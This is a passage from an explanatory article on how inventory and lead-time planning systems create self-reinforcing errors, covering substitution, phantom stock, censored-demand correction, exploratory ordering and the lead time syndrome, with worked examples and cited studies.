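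Suppose the airline doesn't know that flexible customers exist. It assumes that 75 people want cheap tickets and 75 want full-fare ones, so it holds back 70 seats. This mistake does limited harm, as revenue is still about 91. The harm grows when the airline updates its forecast from actual full-fare sales. Kleywegt and colleagues simulated this ten times, starting each run with all 100 seats held back. Over up to 2,000 flights, the number held back fell towards zero, the worst possible value. Revenue with no seats held back is about 71, so the airline would have earned more by sticking with its wrong assumption than by updating it from sales data.

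Part of the fall in this simulation comes from ordinary censoring, since the airline can't record full-fare sales beyond the seats it has. But Kleywegt and colleagues find that the spiral can also occur when the airline counts every full-fare request, including those it turns away, because the flexible customers who bought cheap tickets never made one.

The same thing can happen on a shop shelf. Suppose a shelf holds 120 packs of coffee, divided between a premium brand and a cheap one. Each week 40 customers want only the premium brand, 40 want only the cheap one, and 40 will buy either but take the cheap one if it is there. The customers arrive in mixed order. The planner gives the premium brand one place for each pack in its forecast and fills the rest of the shelf with the cheap brand.

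The shop starts with 80 premium packs and 40 cheap ones. The cheap packs sell out, half of them to flexible customers. The other 20 flexible customers buy premium, as do the 40 customers who buy only that brand, so premium sales are 60. The next version therefore stocks 60 premium packs and 60 cheap ones. This time 30 flexible customers find a cheap pack, and premium sales fall to 50. Premium stock then falls to 50, 45 and 42.5 in successive versions and settles at 40, where every flexible customer buys the cheap brand. If a premium pack earns 6, a cheap one earns 1 and a leftover costs 1, weekly profit falls from 380 to 320.

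In terms of the earlier recursion, this loop has a stable part of 20 and a β of 0.5, so it settles quickly and the final forecast is accurate. The premium brand never runs out, so a correction for lost sales would not change its forecast. With the cheap brand, which does sell out at first, the correction would make matters worse, because the planner would estimate its full demand at 80 and give it 80 places straight away.

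As with promotions, the remedy is to forecast premium sales separately for each situation the planner can create, because demand for the premium brand is 60 in one arrangement and 40 in another. The company can estimate premium sales when, for example, 40 cheap packs are on the shelf, provided it stores what else was available each week.

### Phantom stock

Companies often don't know how much stock they have, though we assumed they did in describing the loops so far. The stock record reflects only logged deliveries and sales, so theft, breakage and miscounted deliveries make it differ from what is on the shelf. Units that are in the record but not on the shelf are called phantom stock.

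Suppose an item sells 2 units a day on average and the planner refills the shelf each night to a target of 3. One day an employee logs a case of 5 units that never arrived, so the record is 5 too high. The shelf sells out within a couple of days, but the record still shows 5. Since 5 is above the target, the planner orders nothing. There is nothing to sell, so the record stays at 5 and the planner orders nothing the next night either.

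This can continue until somebody looks at the shelf. Meanwhile, each day adds a line to the sales data showing 5 in stock and 0 sold. This is worse than a normal stockout, because when recorded stock is zero, a well-designed planner can treat the day's sales as a lower bound on demand. With 5 units on record, that correction doesn't apply, and the planner treats the zero sales as a lack of demand. Retraining then lowers the forecast, which lowers the target and makes an order even less likely.

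A small error in stock records is enough to make a planner order too little. *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems* (Kang and Gershwin, 2004) simulated an item with average demand of 10 units a day and a three-day lead time. The system ordered 50 units whenever recorded stock, including goods on order, fell to 41 or less. With accurate records, only 0.5% of demand went unmet. Kang and Gershwin then let a few units disappear without being recorded and ran the system for a year with no stock count. When the losses equaled 1% of demand, or one unit every ten days, 17% of demand went unmet. When they equaled 2.4%, more than half of demand went unmet.

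Every stolen unit widens the gap between recorded stock and the stock on the shelf, and no sale or delivery closes it. At first the shelf runs empty for a day or so before the next delivery. Once the gap exceeds 41 units, the shelf empties before the record falls to 41, the level that triggers an order, so the system never orders again. Kang and Gershwin call this a replenishment freeze. The sales lost to empty shelves were ten to twenty times the number of units stolen.

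Faster delivery made the problem worse. A shop that can restock immediately needs little safety stock, so its reorder point is low and a small error in its stock records is enough to freeze reordering. With immediate delivery and 1% losses, the freeze came after 95 days on average, and three quarters of the year's demand went unmet. With a two-day lead time, it came after 349 days. Companies that use planning software to hold less stock therefore depend more on accurate records.

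Kang and Gershwin's system used a fixed reorder point and did not learn, so the inaccurate stock record alone caused these losses. A planner that also lowered its reorder point as sales fell would probably stop ordering sooner. However, real employees sometimes notice an empty shelf, which the simulation did not include.

### How common it is, and what it costs

Stock records are often wrong. DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, compared nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer with physical counts and found that 65% were inaccurate. Rekik, Oliva and colleagues (2025), in *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing*, found almost the same share in 11 stores of a British grocer, with 39% of records too high and 25% too low. Only the records that are too high create phantom stock. A record that is too low makes the planner order more than it needs,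 which costs money but keeps the goods available to customers.

Kang and Gershwin also simulate realistic losses. They cite a survey of European consumer goods companies in which retailers' unexplained losses came to about 1% of sales. They also describe a test in which observers visited dozens of stores every week to count one manufacturer's best-selling product. The stock records were exactly right at the start, but eight weeks later they were too high by an average of 5% of the quantity sold.

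Estimates of the cost vary widely. Rekik and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which DeHoratius and Raman put the loss from frozen items at about 1% of sales, a figure they considered a lower bound. Rekik, Syntetos and Glock (2019), in *Measuring the sales impact of improving inventory records*, estimated that accurate records could raise sales by 4–8%.

The largest figure comes from a field experiment by Rekik and colleagues. They took two similar city-center convenience stores and had all the stock in one recounted, about six months after both stores' previous count. They then compared sales of 5,657 products in the two months before and after the recount. Sales in the recounted store rose by about 11% relative to the other store. Because the experiment compared only two stores, a local event such as a competitor closing could account for some of this increase. But the entire gain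 came from items whose records had overstated the stock, and a local event would be unlikely to affect only those items. The evidence that the recount raised sales is therefore convincing, but the size of the increase could easily differ in other stores, especially larger ones.

Supply Chain Now's *The Sales You're Losing to an Inventory Record* reports that the gain was nearly three times as large for perishable goods and bigger in the second month than in the first. Forecasts recovering from a run of false zeros would produce that pattern, though the experiment wasn't designed to test that explanation.

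Wrong stock records also distort demand estimates in companies that correct for stockouts. Steeneck, Eng-Larsson and Jauffred (2016), in *Estimating Demand for Substitutable Products when Inventory Records are Unreliable*, found that ignoring the unreliability made demand estimates 5% too low on average in the product category they studied, and that estimates of lost sales captured only a fraction of the true figure. The error can be much larger, even total, for particular items at particular stores, because phantom stock is concentrated there.

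### Spotting it from zero sales

The simplest test for phantom stock is to find items that have stopped selling even though the record shows them in stock. If customers arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of selling nothing for n days is e^(−rn), where r is average daily sales. For an item that sells 2 a day, the chance of four days without a sale is e^−8, or about 1 in 3,000, so somebody should check the shelf after a gap that long.

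Retraining can switch this alarm off. Suppose the planner forecasts demand as average sales over the last 28 days, and the shelf was empty for 21 of them. If the item sold 2 a day on the other 7, the forecast is now 7 × 2 / 28 = 0.5 a day. With that forecast, the chance of four days without a sale is e^−2, or about 1 in 7. This is common in a store with thousands of items, so the test no longer flags the item, even though the shelf is still empty.

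Counting the whole run of empty days instead of the last four helps for a while. At a forecast of 0.5, the chance of 21 days without a sale is still about 1 in 36,000. But by day 28 the forecast is zero, so the test would expect a run of empty days of any length. The test should therefore keep using the forecast from the day of the last sale until the item sells again or somebody checks the shelf.

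Even then, the test is slow for items that rarely sell. An item that sells once every ten days needs 80 days without a sale to provide the same evidence as four days for the item above. Kang and Gershwin simulated a system that reset the record to zero after any day without sales, which worked well in their setting because a day with no demand almost never occurred. They warn that the same rule would overstock slow sellers. The test also can't detect the error when the record shows 8 units and the shelf holds 3, because the item sells normally until those 3 are gone. And a real collapse in demand, such as for sunscreen in October, can produce the same run of days without sales as an empty shelf. Checking such a false alarm takes only a short walk, so a store can tolerate quite a few of them.

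If a store's forecast comes only from its own sales, a run of zeros lowers the forecast until zero sales no longer trigger an alarm. Forecasting from other stores' sales avoids this problem. In *Near-Optimal Entrywise Anomaly Detection for Low-Rank Matrices with Sub-Exponential Noise*, Farias, Li and Peng (2020) arrange sales in a table with a row for each store and a column for each product. They assume that a few underlying patterns, such as store size or local taste, explain most of the table. Their method estimates these patterns and flags cells where sales are well below what the rest of the table predicts. A store's own run of zeros has little influence on that prediction.

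Farias and colleagues tested the method on weekly sales of 290 products at 2,481 stores. They had no record of which shelves had been empty, so they lowered the sales in randomly chosen cells and checked whether the method could find them. Given one altered cell and one normal cell, it rated the altered one as more suspicious 67% of the time. Guessing would get 50%, and an ideal detector that knew every true sales rate would get 73%. The method comes close to the ideal, but even the ideal result is modest because average sales were under three units a week, which makes a bad week hard to tell from an empty shelf.

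Other detectors are trained on direct observations of shelves. Hsu, Jain and colleagues, in *Detecting and Predicting Phantom Inventory Using Random Forest and LSTM Models*, used a month of data from a US grocery store where cameras recorded the shelves every hour. About 80% of their model's alerts were correct, and it found about 80% of the phantom stock. They split the data into training and test sets at random instead of by date, so days from the same empty spell could be in both sets. The model would therefore probably do worse on a new month. A much larger project, reported by Cardiff University (2026), used 1.3 million audit observations from six grocery retailers. Its model flags more than 80% of phantom stock cases and finds about 19% more record errors than leading conventional methods. A company that trained a detector only on its own sales and stock records would have no reliable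 examples of empty shelves.

### What a recount fixes

A physical count corrects the stock record to match what is on the shelf. In the example, the record changes from 5 to 0, the planner orders that night, and the item is back on sale. Even counting just twice a year greatly reduced the stock needed to keep unmet demand low in Kang and Gershwin's simulations.

The alternatives are less reliable. Extra safety stock only delays the freeze, and it gets expensive. To keep unmet demand at 0.5%, Kang and Gershwin had to raise the reorder point from 41 to 73 when losses were 1%, and to 145 when they were 3%. Subtracting the expected losses from the record every day costs nothing. It worked very well, but only when the estimate was right. With losses estimated at 3%, unmet demand was 2.2% if the estimate was correct, and it rose quickly if true losses were higher. If true losses were 2 percentage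 points lower than the estimate, the store held more than twice the stock it needed.

Stock counts can also introduce errors. Rekik and colleagues cite a 1960 study of a US government supply facility in which about 80% of discrepancies came from the procedures for correcting them. They also found no sales benefit from correcting records that were already right or too low. A company with limited staff should therefore first count the items most likely to have phantom stock, particularly perishables and items it restocks often.

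A recount doesn't correct the sales history. If the store discovers the empty shelf after 21 days, the forecast is still 0.5 a day, and the planner's target for an item with that demand is 1 unit instead of 3. With 1 unit on the shelf each morning, the store sells 0.86 a day on average. Suppose the next version excludes the false zeros by learning only from the days after the count. It forecasts 0.86, and its target is still 1. Phantom stock has led to the ordinary sold-out loop, and the store permanently loses more than half of the item's demand. Another count won't fix this, because the stock record is already correct.

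The company therefore has to correct the sales history as well as the stock record. The count shows that the shelf is empty but not when it sold out. The item was certainly in stock at the last recorded sale, so the company should mark every later day as "demand unknown" and go back to the forecast from before sales stopped. It should also keep the old stock figures next to the corrected ones, because they explain why the planner didn't order. From then on, a sold-out shelf shows up as zero in the record, and the planner can again tell whether a day without sales was due to a lack of demand or an empty shelf.

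## Estimating lost sales and ordering extra to learn demand

Keeping better stockout records costs almost nothing, and a statistical correction takes some of an analyst's time. Ordering extra stock to learn how much customers really want costs money every time, so a company should try it only after doing the other two.

### Recording when the shelf emptied

A company should at least record whether an item ran out each week, which is called a stockout flag. If a slow seller starts every week with 15 units and sells them all, its sales are the same whether customers wanted 15 or 25. Besbes and Muharremoglu prove that when demand comes in whole units like this, the need to order extra almost disappears once the company records whether it lost any sales. Their flag is stricter than a record of an empty shelf, because it is set only when at least one customer left without the item.

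Shops can record some of the demand they miss when an item sells out. Besbes and Muharremoglu suggest putting up signs that tell customers to ask staff about missing items, which saves some sales and lets staff count the requests. Staff can also note when a customer accepts a substitute, and an online shop can count clicks on a product that has sold out.

The time of the stockout is even more useful. In the two-week example near the start, the shop sold out at 114 units in the week when customers wanted 130. If customers come at a steady pace seven days a week, the 114 units last 6.14 days, until Sunday morning. Dividing 114 by 6.14 gives 18.6 units a day, or 130 for the full week.

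Real shops have busy and quiet days, so the planner should divide sales by the share of a week's sales normally made by the time stock runs out. If the 114 units are gone by Friday evening and 70% of sales normally come by then, the estimate is 114 / 0.7, or about 163. A random rush can empty the shelf early and make the estimate too high. Pooling the weeks reduces this error. In the two-week example, the shop sold 90 + 114 = 204 units in 13.14 days of availability, or 109 a week, close to the true average of 110.

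Jain, Rudi and Wang (2015), in *Demand Estimation and Ordering Under Censoring*, used a large numerical study to measure the benefit of recording when sales occur. A company that knows whether it stocked out, but not when, earns less than one that sees all demand. Recording the timing of sales removed 76.1% of that difference on average. For Poisson or normal demand with an unknown mean, they also prove that the stockout time contains all the useful timing information, so the company doesn't need to analyze the time of every sale.

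### Correcting the estimate by hand

The standard correction for censored data is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which Kaplan and Meier published in 1958 and which is now common in studies of patient survival. It doesn't assume that demand follows a normal curve or any other particular shape. Suppose a shop usually stocks 120 units, but late deliveries leave it short in two of six weeks:

| Week | Stock | Sales | Sold out |
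|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 90 | no |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | yes |
| 3 | 120 | 118 | no |
| 4 | 95 | 95 | yes |
| 5 | 120 | 80 | no |
| 6 | 120 | 108 | no |

The calculation gives each week a weight of 1/6 and works upward from the lowest sales:

1. The weeks with sales of 80 and 90 keep their weights, because their demand is fully known.
2. The week with sales of 95 sold out, so its demand was at least 95. Its weight is split equally among the three weeks with higher sales (100, 108 and 118), which now have 1/6 + 1/18 = 2/9 each.
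3. The week with sales of 100 also sold out. Its 2/9 is split between the weeks with sales of 108 and 118, which end up with 1/3 each.

The estimated chance that demand is at most 90 is therefore 1/3, rising to 2/3 for 108 and 1 for 118. A planner set to cover demand in 75% of weeks should stock 118. If it treated sales as demand, it would count five of the six weeks at or below 108 and stock only 108.

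For longer records, a formula is quicker. Rank the n weeks by sales, from lowest to highest. The chance that demand is at most z is:

F(z) = 1 − the product of (n − i) / (n − i + 1)

The product covers every week that did not sell out and had sales of z or less, and i is the week's rank. For z = 108, this gives 1 − (5/6 × 4/5 × 1/2) = 2/3, as before.

Suppose the shop had only 110 units in week 3 and sold them all. The estimated chance of demand being at most 108 is still 2/3, but in the remaining third of weeks demand could be anything above 110, such as 111 or 300. The records therefore don't show the demand level that covers 75% of weeks, which the planner needs. More weeks with 110 units on the shelf would make the 2/3 estimate more precise but add no information about demand above 110.

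Hssaine and Sinclair (2024), in *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem*, prove that if the best order is above the highest stock the company has ever held, no statistical method can guarantee that regret will shrink to zero, even with unlimited data. Regret is the expected cost of an order minus the expected cost of the best order. In the running example, a planner whose orders have drifted down to 99.6 units has a regret of 32.3 − 25.4 = 6.9 a week.

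Their own algorithm therefore starts with a test that a manager can also do by hand, which is to count how often stock covered demand in the weeks at the highest stock level. If that share is clearly above the critical fractile, the best order is within the range already tried. If it is clearly below, the best order is higher than any in the records. At 99.6 units, the shop covers demand in 49% of weeks, well below its critical fractile of 75%, so its best order is higher than any it has tried.

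Kaplan-Meier also assumes that the stock level is unrelated to that week's demand. This is reasonable when stock varies because of late deliveries, but not when the planner stocks more before holidays. In that case, the calculation would use holiday sales to fill in the missing demand of ordinary weeks, so the company should group similar weeks before applying the correction.

Substitution can make a shop count the same customers twice when it corrects for lost sales. If 16 customers find an item sold out and 8 of them buy a similar one, correcting the first item's record adds back all 16 sales, but the second item's record still includes the extra 8. *Demand Estimation with Unobserved Stockout Substitution* (2026) deals with the harder case in which the company doesn't know when each item sold out, so it can't tell which products later customers had to choose from. The problem is smaller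 when customers rarely switch. *Bayesian Inference of Arrival Rate and Substitution Behavior from Sales Transaction Data* (2015) found that cookie buyers rarely switched, and estimated that the seller lost 791 oatmeal, 707 double chocolate and 1,535 chocolate chip sales to stockouts over 151 periods.

A company can test its correction for lost sales on *FreshRetailNet-50K* (2025), a public dataset of fresh-food sales with stockouts marked, before applying the correction to its own orders.

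### What a few exploratory orders add

An exploratory order is larger than usual so that the company can observe demand above its normal stock level. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, calculated the value of such orders to a planner that uses Kaplan-Meier. Their planner has 50 past observations and aims to cover demand in 80% of periods. Most observations come from periods when stock was 80% of the highest possible demand. The rest come from exploratory orders large enough to meet any demand.

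The planner's worst-case regret is its expected regret under whichever demand distribution makes it do worst. Replacing one of the 50 ordinary observations with an exploratory one cuts this by about 23.5%, and replacing five cuts it by about 61%. For an item whose demand never exceeds 150, with a cost of 4 per missing unit and 1 per surplus unit, the worst-case regret is about 32 a week with no exploratory orders, 25 with one and 13 with five. Most real items are easier to plan for than the worst case, so their gains would usually be smaller.

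Without exploration, performance levels off after only tens of observations, because more weeks at the same stock level provide no information about demand above it. A few large orders can be about as useful as permanently holding much more stock. With stock set at 70% of maximum demand for 95 observations and at the maximum for five, the performance guarantee was about as good as with 100 observations at 90%. Stocking at 90% means holding almost 30% more in every period than stocking at 70%.

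A planner has to correct for lost sales before it can learn from extra orders. If it treats sales as demand, the ordinary observations outweigh the few exploratory ones. Kumar and Mouchtaki found that adding more censored data often made such a planner worse when stock was at 70% of maximum demand. A company without stockout flags can use an existing method that needs only sales and stock levels and performed almost exactly as well as Kaplan-Meier. Inaccurate stock levels, such as phantom stock, would mislead this method.

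Kumar and Mouchtaki also designed a policy that improves on Kaplan-Meier. With five exploratory observations out of 50, its worst-case regret was about 5.3% above the lowest any policy could guarantee with all 50 demands fully visible.

### What one exploratory order costs

Suppose the shop in the running example raises its stock to 140 units for one week, which is enough to cover demand in about 98% of weeks. Shortages and leftovers then cost an average of 40.7, compared with 25.4 at the best stock level of 113.5 units, so the exploratory order adds an average of 15.3 to that week's cost.

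Ordering extra to learn demand costs less when the planner has already drifted. At 99.6 units the shop is paying 32.3 a week, and a week at 140 costs 8.4 more, so five such weeks cost about 42 extra. If the new data bring the planner back to 113.5, the shop saves 6.9 a week and recovers the money in about six weeks. For a planner stuck at 90 units, a normal week costs 45.8, which is more than a week at 140.

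An exploratory order adds no information about demand in about half of all weeks, because demand stays below 99.6 and the normal stock would have been enough to measure it.

### Choosing when to explore

The simplest approach is to place exploratory orders on a fixed schedule. For demand in whole units without a lost-sales flag, Besbes and Muharremoglu show that the number of exploratory periods should grow with the logarithm of the total number of periods. A shop could explore in weeks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on, with six exploratory orders in the first year and four in the next nine years. This schedule is easy to explain to suppliers, but it assumes that demand never changes.

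Thompson sampling explores more when the demand estimate is more uncertain. The planner keeps a range of plausible demand levels, with a probability for each. Every week it draws one at random according to these probabilities and orders the amount that would be best if that level were correct. At first the range is wide, so some draws produce large orders. As the range narrows, the orders vary less.

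Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Thompson Sampling for Repeated Newsvendor*, explain why this method doesn't get stuck on small orders. In the simplest version of their model, estimated average demand is roughly total sales divided by the number of weeks that did not sell out. Four weeks with sales of 50 each give an estimate of 50 if the item never sold out, but 100 if it sold out twice. Repeated stockouts therefore raise later orders. Chen, Qin and colleagues also prove a limit on total regret that grows roughly with the square root of time, so the limit on average weekly regret roughly halves when the number of weeks quadruples. In simulations of 600 periods, the method beat three others. The analysis assumes perishable stock, a record of which weeks sold out, independent demand from week to week and a Weibull demand curve (a flexible family of curves) whose shape the planner already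 knows.

In-context posterior sampling depends less on choosing the right curve. *In-Context Learning for Data-Driven Censored Inventory Control* (Mukherjee, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a generative model trained in advance on many sales histories. Each week the model fills in the missing demand. If the shop stocked 114 units and sold out, for example, the model draws a number above 114. It also draws demand for future weeks, and the planner calculates the best order for the completed history. The planner repeats this several times and places the median of the resulting orders. The model's parameters stay fixed, so its draws adapt only through the sales history it receives as input.

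Thompson sampling did as well as this method when it had the right demand model, but much worse when it started from badly wrong assumptions. On SuperStore, a real retail dataset, the method's clearest gains came when stockouts hid a lot of demand. The method begins with three warm-up periods, which can use the largest possible orders. Its theoretical guarantee also requires some chance of a maximum order in every period, however long the method runs, which many shops would find hard to accept.

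Chen and colleagues simulated computing demand at Alibaba Cloud using PIC-RL, a reinforcement learning system that raises orders in response to shortages. It sets capacity by adding a demand forecast, a safety margin based on the forecast's uncertainty, and a correction that rises after shortages and falls after surpluses. When demand exceeds capacity, the system estimates the gap from a normal distribution. With a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 20 and capacity of 114, expected demand when there is a shortage is about 126, so the estimated gap is 12. The penalty for that gap grows with each consecutive shortage, which helps the system end a long run of shortages.

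Chen and colleagues report that PIC-RL reduced service degradation by up to 50%. Its total cost on three demand records was 22.8, 5.4 and 2.4. (They call this "regret", although they don't subtract the cost of the best decision.) A version that used Thompson sampling for its decisions cost 31.8, 11.7 and 15.0, but it had no comparable way to learn from hidden demand, so this result is weak evidence against the method of Chen, Qin and colleagues. PIC-RL didn't have the lowest cost on every record, since swapping in a different forecaster lowered the cost on one of them to 4.3.

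More importantly, these results may not carry over to physical goods. The simulated system can change its capacity at every step, and unused capacity doesn't take up warehouse space or delay the next delivery. Two of the three records also cover only 23 hours. A retailer would need to test PIC-RL with its own lead times and unsold stock before relying on it.

### Perishables, full shelves and unstable demand

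Exploration costs most for goods that spoil. If each leftover in the running example costs 3 instead of 1, the best stock level is 100, and an exploratory order of 140 costs 73 extra. Raising stock to 120 costs 22 extra and reveals full demand in 84% of weeks. For perishables, several modest increases therefore give better value than one large order.

Putting extra stock on display can distort the demand estimate, because a fuller display itself increases sales. In the earlier display example, each extra unit on show added 0.6 sales. Displaying 26 more units would therefore add about 16 sales, which the planner would wrongly count as previously hidden demand. Staff should keep the extra stock in the back room and refill the display to its usual level. If there is no back room, a second delivery during the week can supply the extra stock instead.

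Supplier minimums can make small experiments impossible. If the item comes only in cases of 50 and the shop starts the week with an empty shelf, it must choose between 100 and 150 units, and 150 costs about 18 more. But minimums sometimes push stock above the planner's target, which lets the company observe demand with extra stock without having to arrange an experiment.

Unstable demand is harder to handle, because an exploratory order from last spring may provide no information about demand this autumn. *Learning When to Restart* (2025) proposes a method for detecting changes in demand. It keeps a set of order quantities that could still be best and always orders the largest, so that demand up to that level can be observed. As evidence accumulates, it removes quantities from the set. Ordering the largest quantity could be expensive for perishables while the set still covers a wide range,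 and a company may do better to explore such items briefly at the start of each season.

### Which items to explore first

Many items don't need exploratory orders. In *The Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in the Newsvendor Problem*, Besbes, Chaneton and Moallemi (2017) compared a planner that explores optimally with one that places the best order for the current week alone. In most cases the difference in cost was negligible, often a fraction of a percentage point. It became important only when great uncertainty about the demand distribution coincided with little random variation from week to week and a high chance of stockouts.

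Different assumptions explain why this result seems to conflict with the large gains that Kumar and Mouchtaki found. The planner in Besbes and colleagues' study uses stockout information correctly and, in the cost comparison, has the right family of demand curves, so it can use sales below the stock level to estimate demand above it. Kumar and Mouchtaki assume nothing about the shape of the curve, so their planner can learn about demand above the stock level only by ordering more. How much a company should explore depends on how far it trusts its demand model beyond the stock levels it has tried. Besbes and colleagues also found that hidden demand cost much more than the lack of exploration did, so better records of lost sales may be worth more than a perfect exploration schedule.

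A company should first order extra of items that sell out more often than intended even at their highest stock level, after checking that the stock records are right. Among these, the best candidates are new products and items whose stock has been low for a long time, provided their sales are fairly steady and leftovers are cheap to keep. A tinned food that sells out every week is a good choice, but a company would learn little about the usual demand for an erratic seller from a single large order. Items with very high margins can usually wait, because they rarely sell out.

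## Lead times and routes that confirm the planner's own assumptions

Stocking too little hides the demand that would prove a planner wrong, but assuming too long a lead time can make the assumption come true. Planners use lead times to decide when to start each order, and many update them from recent records. But a factory takes longer when more work is waiting, and the planner decides how much work to send it.

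### How an extra week comes true

Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, links the three quantities involved:

average work in progress = average output rate × average lead time

Suppose a plant finishes 100 units a week and has 400 units in progress, some on machines and the rest waiting. Its lead time is therefore 4 weeks. The planner schedules production to start 4 weeks before each due date.

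After a few late orders, the company raises the planned lead time from 4 weeks to 5. Every order must now start a week earlier, so the plant receives two weeks' work, 200 units, in one week and still finishes 100. Releases then return to 100 a week, but 500 units are now in progress instead of 400, so the realized lead time is 500 / 100 = 5 weeks.

A planned lead time of 6 weeks would have produced an actual lead time of 6 weeks, but anyone who checks the records will conclude that 5 was right. In the earlier recursion, β is 1 and the stable part is zero. Every lead time is a stable point as long as the plant is fully loaded and there is more work to release. At 6 weeks the company has 50% more unfinished goods than at 4 weeks, and it ships no more.

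*Dynamic Planned Lead Times in Production Planning and Control Systems* (Thürer, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) describes a cycle in which late orders prompt staff to lengthen the planned lead time, orders are then released earlier and crowd the plant, more orders are late, and staff lengthen the lead time again. The paper traces the idea to Wight, who described the cycle in 1970, and to Mather and Plossl, who named it the lead time syndrome in 1977.

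In the calculation above, the lead time stops changing at 5 weeks because the planned and realized figures then agree. With a safety margin, it keeps rising. If the planner sets each new lead time 10% above the latest realized one, it plans for 4.4 weeks, then 4.8, 5.3 and 5.9. After eight updates the lead time is 8.6 weeks, with about 860 units in progress and output still at 100 a week.

Such a margin can arise unintentionally. A planner may use the 90th percentile of recorded lead times so that most orders finish on time. If lead times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20% of the average, that percentile is 26% above the average. Rounding up to whole weeks also adds a margin, turning 4.1 weeks into 5. In *Workload-Dependent Lead Times in Production-Inventory Systems*, Uzsoy (2025) cites extensive computational studies in which planning models did significantly better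 with fractional lead times than with whole periods.

A shop that orders from a supplier can start the same loop. For the item in the earlier examples, raising the planned lead time from two weeks to three raises the base-stock level from 323 to 427. The planner then places a one-time order for the extra 104 units, which join the supplier's queue. A large customer could lengthen the supplier's lead time this way, although a small one would make no noticeable difference.

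### Why spare capacity doesn't always help

Most plants have some spare capacity, which should eventually undo the damage. If the plant can finish 110 units a week when it has enough work, it clears the extra 100 units in ten weeks. The lead time then returns to 4 weeks, and orders planned for 5 are finished a week early. Thürer and colleagues recount that Kanet made this argument in 1986, but he also noted that the syndrome assumes managers react to every surge in the backlog. A planner that updates weekly does react this way, because it measures lead times that its previous update is still inflating.

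*The effect of updating lead times on the performance of hierarchical planning systems* (Selçuk, Fransoo and de Kok, 2006) simulates a factory that makes components in a general job shop, where different jobs take different paths between machines, and final products on a line. The planning system periodically re-estimates lead times from the latest production data and uses them to plan new orders. Under certain conditions, frequent updates make lead times erratic and very long. Thürer and colleagues describe these conditions as realistic for a factory with a wide variety of products.

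A later mathematical model separates the effect of updating planned lead times from that of a lack of capacity. In *An explicit analysis of the lead time syndrome* (2009), Selçuk and colleagues modeled a plant making one item as a Markov process, in which the chance of each change depends only on the current state, including the workload and the planned lead time. Updating increased the average workload and the realized lead time but left average utilization unchanged. More frequent updates also made the planned lead time more variable, though frequency mattered less near the extremes of utilization.

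Uneven releases can make the same amount of work take longer. If a plant with a capacity of 100 units a week receives 100 every Monday, it finishes them all by Friday. If it receives 150 one week and 50 the next, it has 50 units left over every second Friday. Its output is the same, but an average of 25 more units are waiting at the end of the week, which by Little's law adds a quarter of a week to the lead time.

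Field evidence is harder to interpret. Knollmann (2014), in *Logistic Target Achievement In Scope Of The Lead Time Syndrome*, found support for Mather and Plossl's account in mathematical models and a case study of one manufacturing process. IESE Insight's *Don't let "planning bullwhip" sting your performance* describes Oerlikon Contraves, a Swiss defense supplier where staff at four levels could change the production plan and "order chasers" pushed urgent jobs through at the expense of ordinary ones. The company met 87% of its due dates but built up a large backlog. In 2003 it moved all planning decisions to a control center with ten experienced staff, abolished the chasers and installed new planning software. The backlog fell from 30,000 working hours to 2,500 in little more than two months.

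These changes were made at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from revising lead times less often. The original problem was also caused by people rather than self-learning software. Still, the fast recovery suggests that planning, rather than a shortage of machines, caused much of the backlog.

### When short lead times do the harm

However, Thürer and colleagues cite two studies, from 1978 and 1985, in which longer planned lead times consistently improved on-time delivery. They also report that many managers don't regard the lead time syndrome as a major concern. They suspected that the effect of longer planned lead times depends on whether a plant makes goods for stock or to order.

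A plant that makes goods for stock can start work on forecast demand, so a longer planned lead time can always bring in more work, but a plant that makes goods to order can start only what customers have already ordered. If such a plant has orders for 600 units and makes 100 a week, a planned lead time of 9 weeks would call for 900 units on the shop floor. There can be at most 600, so the actual lead time can't exceed 6 weeks.

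Thürer and colleagues tested this by simulating a made-to-order plant with six stations, eight products and a bottleneck that was busy 90% of the time. They ran it under two common planning methods, each with constant lead times and with lead times that the system updated from recent results. For the updated lead times, they tried three levels of smoothing and three update intervals.

Constant lead times delivered the most orders on time but left more finished goods in stock. Service improved as the updated lead times became more stable. This contradicts the conjecture only at first sight, because the updated lead times hurt service by becoming too short. When few orders were coming in, queues shrank and the planner shortened its lead times. Jobs could not start before their planned start dates, so orders waited while machines stood idle. The plant then had to do the delayed work when it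 was busy again.

Suppose a plant can finish 100 units a week. Customers have already ordered 60 units for each of the next four weeks and 130 for each of the four weeks after that. With a planned lead time of three weeks, each order can start up to two weeks before the week it is due. The plant finishes 400 units by the end of week 4, when only 240 are due, and meets every due date. If short queues lead the planner to cut the lead time to one week, each order starts in the week it is due. The plant then makes only 60 units a week for the first four weeks, and by the end of week 8 it is 120 units behind.

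Thürer and colleagues tested their explanation by barring planned lead times from falling below the constant values, which were 6 time units at the bottleneck and 4 elsewhere. With this minimum, updated lead times gave better service than constant ones. Work in progress was lower than without the minimum, though still higher than with constant lead times.

These findings are compatible with Selçuk and colleagues' because the planners controlled different things. In the 2009 model, a higher-level planning system could add or cancel orders depending on the planned lead time, so lead time estimates changed the total workload. In Thürer and colleagues' plant, the planner could only move a fixed set of orders earlier or later. Thürer and colleagues did not simulate a plant that makes goods for stock, so their conclusion that longer lead times are harmful only in such plants rests on reasoning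 and earlier studies. Their model also keeps demand fixed, so it leaves out customers who go elsewhere when they are quoted a long wait. Losing those customers would reduce the workload and make the prediction of a long lead time self-defeating.

### A carrier that never gets a second chance

Planners that choose carriers learn only about the ones they use. Suppose a carrier delivers 90% of shipments on time. The planner reviews it after every five shipments and drops it if two or more were late. The carrier has about an 8% chance of failing any one review through bad luck, and an 82% chance of failing at least one of 20 reviews.

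The carrier's latest record then shows at most three on-time deliveries in five, and retraining can't correct this because there are no new trips. If the carrier had been lucky instead, the planner would have kept using it, and later trips would have corrected the inflated record. Pessimistic errors therefore persist, as they do with low stock levels.

If the planner learns only from the past year, the bad trips eventually drop out of its data. The carrier's chances then depend on how the developers handle missing data. A planner that gives unknown carriers an average score may try this one again, while one that requires a recent record will exclude it permanently. Meanwhile, the carrier could have hired more drivers or opened a new depot without any effect on its score.

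### Sending every truck the fastest way

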